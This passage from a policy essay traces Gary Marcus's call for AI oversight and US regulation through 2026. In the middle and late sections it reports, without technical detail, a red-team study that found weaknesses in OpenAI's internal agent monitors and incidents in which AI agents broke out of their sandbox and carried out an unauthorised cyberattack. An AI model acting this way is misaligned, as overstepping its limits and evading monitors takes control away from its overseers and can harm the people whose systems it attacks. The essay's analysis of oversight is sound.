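By late 2026 the United States had something like review before release, but without the agency or the public rules Marcus had asked for. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* described it as setting up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. Officials would use the time to look for cybersecurity threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that the order stopped short of formal licensing or compulsory clearance. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed either unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

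Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration approved a broad release. Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with rather different politics, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

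The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing details of a hacking test might help hackers. But Tech Policy Press suggested in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials could classify the tests and still publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review.

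These events tested Marcus's idea of a recall power. The government showed that it could take a model off the market quickly, but it did so without a published standard or a review by independent scientists. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of licensing. Transformer suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of the company's models. That motive is unproven, and the Center for American Progress article allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether such a decision was made for sound safety reasons or political ones.

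The same problem could arise in the Cabinet-level agency Marcus proposed in 2023, because its head would answer to the same president. Marcus said little about what evidence should justify a recall or how a company could appeal. Conner's proposals would help address this. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, along with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

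Marcus is not satisfied with the new arrangement either. On 5 October he argued that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). Moriarty's summary describes the White House approach as self-policing, which is in tension with the charge of de facto licensing. Both descriptions are partly true. No public rule requires a company to submit its model, but a company that releases one against the government's wishes now has reason to fear the consequences.

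### Scientists inside OpenAI

Marcus also wanted independent scientists to have access to AI systems. In 2026 OpenAI gave two outsiders more access than it had given the testers of GPT-4, although for a different purpose. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring.

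This was serious access, and METR published an account in October that was unflattering to OpenAI. But it was a pilot that depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the work covered the system as it stood on 21 July, leaving out changes already under way. The testers were examining OpenAI's internal monitoring, not reviewing a model before release, and had no role in deciding whether a model was safe enough for the public. The examiners Marcus proposed could have demanded more information and held up a release until they got it.

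Outside investigators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

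The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, future investigations could be less informative, whatever OpenAI intended. A law that gave examiners a right to information could also specify what employees may tell them, so that the company under examination would not decide this alone.

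## How the testimony was received, and whether "Trust us" was fair

At the 2023 hearing, Durbin told the witnesses he could not recall large corporations ever coming before Congress to plead for regulation. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". His remark points to the main objection to Marcus's line, which is that both company witnesses asked for rules, an odd request if the companies' preferred plan was "Trust us".

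### Altman in the headlines

Much of the coverage shared Durbin's surprise. PBS News Hour's *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed* (2023) put Altman in the headline and did not play the "Trust us" line, although Marcus was the programme's guest that evening. Marcus told interviewer William Brangham that he "couldn't have been more satisfied with the meeting". Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* presented Marcus as supporting Altman's idea for an agency. TechCrunch said the senators concentrated on Altman partly because he repeatedly asked for regulation, whereas most chief executives beg Congress to leave their industry alone.

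Fox News (2023) gave Marcus more prominence. Its report began with his warning and quoted both "trust us" and his question, "But why should we?" According to Fox News, he dismissed the companies' safety programmes as platitudes, a word he did not use in his opening statement. The report also noted that Altman and Montgomery had both invited federal oversight. *TIME* reprinted Marcus's speech under the headline "In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech". That also went a little further than the speech, in which he had only asked why anyone should trust the companies.

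Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), published the day after the hearing, also began with Altman. It described both the bipartisan calls for tougher regulation and industry leaders' desire for stricter disclosure requirements as surprising. It did not mention "Trust us", but its view of the remedy was close to Marcus's. Brookings warned that without a new agency, finance, health, transport and other sectors would each have different AI rules, a "Tower of Babel" that would leave many people dissatisfied.

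People who worry about AI catastrophes had mixed feelings about Marcus as an ally. On one AI safety forum, a commenter complained that nearly all his predictions had been wrong. Another thought he was the only serious safety advocate among the witnesses but offered little contrast to the politically skilful Altman. A third was pleased that the idea of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities got so much attention and that nobody seemed to object to it.

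### Too kind to the companies, or too hard on them

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the falling cost of training would let people who ignored the rules build capable models. They also thought licensing would strengthen the leading companies and concentrate the market in a few firms. If most products then ran on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all.

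Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that making developers ask permission would hold back useful inventions. Their article *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) opposed such a requirement and favored relying on existing law to deal with harms.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument weakens Altman's proposal more than Marcus's, because Marcus's threshold would have exempted most start-ups. Chilson and Thierer's objection is harder for Marcus to answer, because the outside review he wanted before any large release would have made the public wait longer for some tools that turned out to be harmless.

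### Marcus's second thoughts

Marcus himself soon became worried about industry influence. On 12 June 2023 he published "Two Models of AI Oversight", which *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, later reprinted. In the essay (Marcus, 2023, *Controlling AI*), he called the hearing in many ways the highlight of his career. Before it began, he wrote, Altman told him that he supported an international agency for AI. Marcus, taken off guard, told him to tell the Senate, and was amazed when Altman did.

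The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had since called for international AI bodies modelled on CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Marcus was pleased but "really, really worried" about regulatory capture. He feared that governments would write rules that entrenched the leading companies and did too little for everyone else. He thought a tweet by the British technology expert Rachel Coldicutt captured this danger well. He disliked official meetings with technology executives where independent scientists were absent or barely mentioned.

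In his testimony, Marcus used "Trust us" to warn about a lack of binding rules. In June he was warning about a different danger, binding rules written by the companies themselves. A company could sincerely oppose having no rules and still benefit greatly from writing them. Besides the review and audits he proposed to the senators, he wanted strong liability laws, labels on AI-generated content and a rule that companies use copyrighted work only with permission.

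Marcus still believed that Altman was "at least in part sincere", but he thought this made little difference. He understood, from what he called rumour, that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's models and could do what it liked with them, so Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could race ahead even if Altman wanted to slow down. The rumour is weak evidence of Microsoft's rights, but the broader point, that one chief executive's sincerity cannot restrain another company, does not depend on it.

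### What the companies wanted in 2023

The best defence of "Trust us" is that it described how AI companies operated at the time. Marcus told TechCrunch that any company could release a product to 100 million customers without government or scientific supervision. His examples were Bing and LLaMA, a language model that Meta had let outsiders use and adapt. As far as he knew, Meta had consulted nobody, and he called the release "a little bit careless".

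Marcus's claim that "Trust us" was the companies' *preferred* plan is harder to defend. OpenAI's Altman had asked for licences, and IBM's Montgomery for rules on high-risk uses. Their companies were not a good sample of Big Tech, since OpenAI was still fairly small and IBM sold mostly to businesses. Microsoft and Google, which were larger, both proposed government oversight but disagreed about its form. Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a plan that included a new agency and licences for highly capable models. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, with central technical guidance, rather than a "Department of AI".

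A company that asks for regulation in general may not accept the specific law that legislators write. The European Union was already drafting the AI Act, and on 24 May 2023 Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (*TIME*, June 2023) used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a category with heavy legal duties. OpenAI was opposing a particular rule, and most of the evidence dates from before the hearing. Its position was also defensible, and close to the one Montgomery argued openly in the Senate. Still, the documents show that OpenAI, despite its public enthusiasm for regulation, opposed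 strict rules on the models it was already selling.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to share information about risks. IBM signed up in September. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and they carried no penalties of their own. Of everything the companies put in writing, these commitments came closest to "Trust us". They were somewhat better than the phrase suggests because they included outside testing, but the companies kept control over who did the testing and what happened afterwards.

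### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman's position on approval before release changed more clearly. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe in creating a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and Altman could oppose a heavy-handed system and still support a lighter one. But the licensing he had proposed in 2023 was also a form of prior approval, and he did not defend it in his answer.

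AI companies' responses to two California bills provide evidence on both sides. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed its successor, SB 53. The company also preferred federal rules, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". SB 53 became law that month and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

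Anthropic was more cautious about giving the government power to stop a release. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

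Anthropic's draft bill shows that the company did not simply want to be left alone, but it reversed the burden of proof that Marcus had proposed. He wanted developers to convince reviewers, before a large release, that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to prove that the product was dangerous. When the evidence is uncertain, as it often is with a new model, Marcus's rule would delay a release that Anthropic's would allow.

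On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable, but he offered to work with OpenAI. If the companies set the limits and judge the safeguards themselves, this is still self-regulation, though stricter than each company deciding alone.

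### When the White House said "self-police"

By September 2026 some industry leaders were asking for more federal oversight than the president wanted. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described urgent industry warnings meeting "political intransigence in Washington". PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reported that on 29 September President Trump announced an accord in which leading companies promised to supervise their own AI development. Many of the executives who had come to Washington had called for a slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents went rogue.

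The industry was also divided on this. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week "ebullient" about the hands-off approach, and they may well have preferred "Trust us" as a plan.

Marcus's line was therefore a fair description of the system in 2023 but a caricature of what OpenAI and IBM requested that day. The companies' later behaviour makes the caricature more accurate than it first looked, especially where OpenAI resisted rules that would have applied to its own products. But asking for weak or distant rules is different from asking for none, and Marcus's phrase obscures that difference and describes the problem less well than his June essay did.

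### Bills in Congress

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law that drew on several ideas from the hearing. The framework, which did not become law, would have had an independent body license and audit companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, and monitor the technology. People harmed by AI would have been able to sue, as Hawley had wanted, and Section 230 would not have protected the companies. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a licence, so it was stricter than Altman's proposal, which left current products alone.

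In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Of the senators' bills, it is the closest to the pre-release review that Marcus and Altman discussed in 2023. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation. The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the chance to act before the November elections had nearly gone.

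Other senators were negotiating a broader bill. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. States would lose some of their own powers, so whether the bill improved matters would depend on how the federal powers worked in practice.

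Late in the month, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a more modest proposal for disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. But the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner of Virginia from advancing his own AI safety bill. He promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

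Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trump supports self-policing, so his signature is doubtful.

### Marcus in the autumn of 2026

Marcus returned to PBS on 31 August 2026 for Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, an interview about the Hugging Face break-in. He called for compulsory standards that change with the technology, and for criminal liability when a company ignores them and causes harm. He compared this to finance, where firms have to follow best practice. He said the standards should include monitoring what agents do and testing whether their sandboxes work as closed environments that keep them off the internet.

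Marcus's claim that OpenAI had failed to do basic sandboxing was too strong, since OpenAI had put the agents in an environment it believed was isolated, and the isolation failed. His complaint about monitoring was better supported. He quoted an agent's statement that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", which a competent monitor should have noticed. His remedy also needs to specify who writes the standards, which he left out. If the industry writes them, they could be subject to the capture he warned about in 2023, even with criminal penalties attached.

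On the day Trump announced the accord, Marcus was on PBS again, in an interview with Geoff Bennett titled *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026) turned the interview into a school lesson, with questions about Marcus's view of the risks and when the United States should set up independent evaluators. Six days after the interview, Marcus warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives, and Moriarty reported his concern that the White House's approach left infrastructure vulnerable.

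Yet Marcus opposed the toughest bill on offer, a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing the Republican Congress.

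Marcus objected to the Sanders-Casar proposal on 3 September, the day it was announced and almost three weeks before the legislation was unveiled. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thought that measuring AI against people was harder than the bill allowed for, that an authoritarian government could use this difficulty to manipulate the rules, and that the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers. He was open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years.

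His point about measurement is serious, because a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years needs a clear line, and human cognitive ability does not provide one. The complaint about hypothetical dangers is less convincing. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the abilities the new agency would have developers remove, and OpenAI's agents had carried out such an attack in July. The summary also includes work towards a worldwide ban, which partly answers the charge that the bill is unilateral, although other countries might refuse to join.

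Marcus wrote in the same post that the country "certainly" needed an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. A federal department is the most literal version of the Cabinet-level organisation he had asked for, and the bill's approval requirement resembles the pre-release review he had proposed. But he rejected a prohibition that only Congress could lift. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could build more powerful and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus thought this requirement would give companies a reason to do the safety research needed to meet it.
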